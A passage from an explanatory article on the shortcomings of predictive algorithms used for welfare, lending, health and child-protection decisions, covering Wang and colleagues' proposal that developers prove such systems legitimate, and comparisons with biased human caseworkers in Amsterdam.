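7. People adapt to the score. Some open credit cards they do not need in order to look more creditworthy.

The researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences. These were COMPAS, Allegheny County's tool, the care-management system Impact Pro, systems that score job applicants, students, borrowers and life insurance customers, and one that scores Facebook users' risk of suicide. They found direct or partial evidence of all seven shortcomings in all eight systems.

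Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. At present, critics have to prove that each new system does harm. Under this proposal, developers would first have to answer 27 questions based on the seven shortcomings. The standard would be highest where the consequences are severe, where people cannot go elsewhere, and where the system imposes a burden such as detention. It would be much lower for a travel company that predicts who wants a holiday.

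Some of the evidence is partial and comes from similar systems, and the researchers picked the eight systems for their importance, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. Several of the shortcomings also have at least partial remedies, such as the better target for Impact Pro and training on uninvestigated calls, which Coston and colleagues tried. Wang and colleagues accept that developers can make such changes, but say these require more data, more assumptions and more local work. A system that needs all of this loses much of its appeal as a cheap product that works anywhere.

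### Compared with what?

If an agency rejects a system, somebody still has to decide who gets the loan, the visit or the investigation. Wang and colleagues themselves list the usual complaints that human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and often biased. It also doesn't require anyone to state a goal, even vaguely. At the food charity, a fifth of the organisations received most of the food, partly because staff tended to remember the ones they had recently helped. The staff had never decided that the food should be distributed this way.

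Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors only because it was building an algorithm. It found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on these caseworkers, and it has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told journalists, according to the Pulitzer Center. If a city has to test only the new system, a biased older process can continue untested.

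This reply does not justify choosing the system over caseworkers. A single model applies the same mistake to everyone, while different caseworkers make different mistakes. Instead of relying on a model or a caseworker's intuition, an agency can also publish simple rules, draw lots among everyone who qualifies, or pay for more places so that fewer people miss out. Wang and colleagues discuss all three options and admit that none is easy.

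An agency can also change what its system predicts. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system would have many of the seven shortcomings, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
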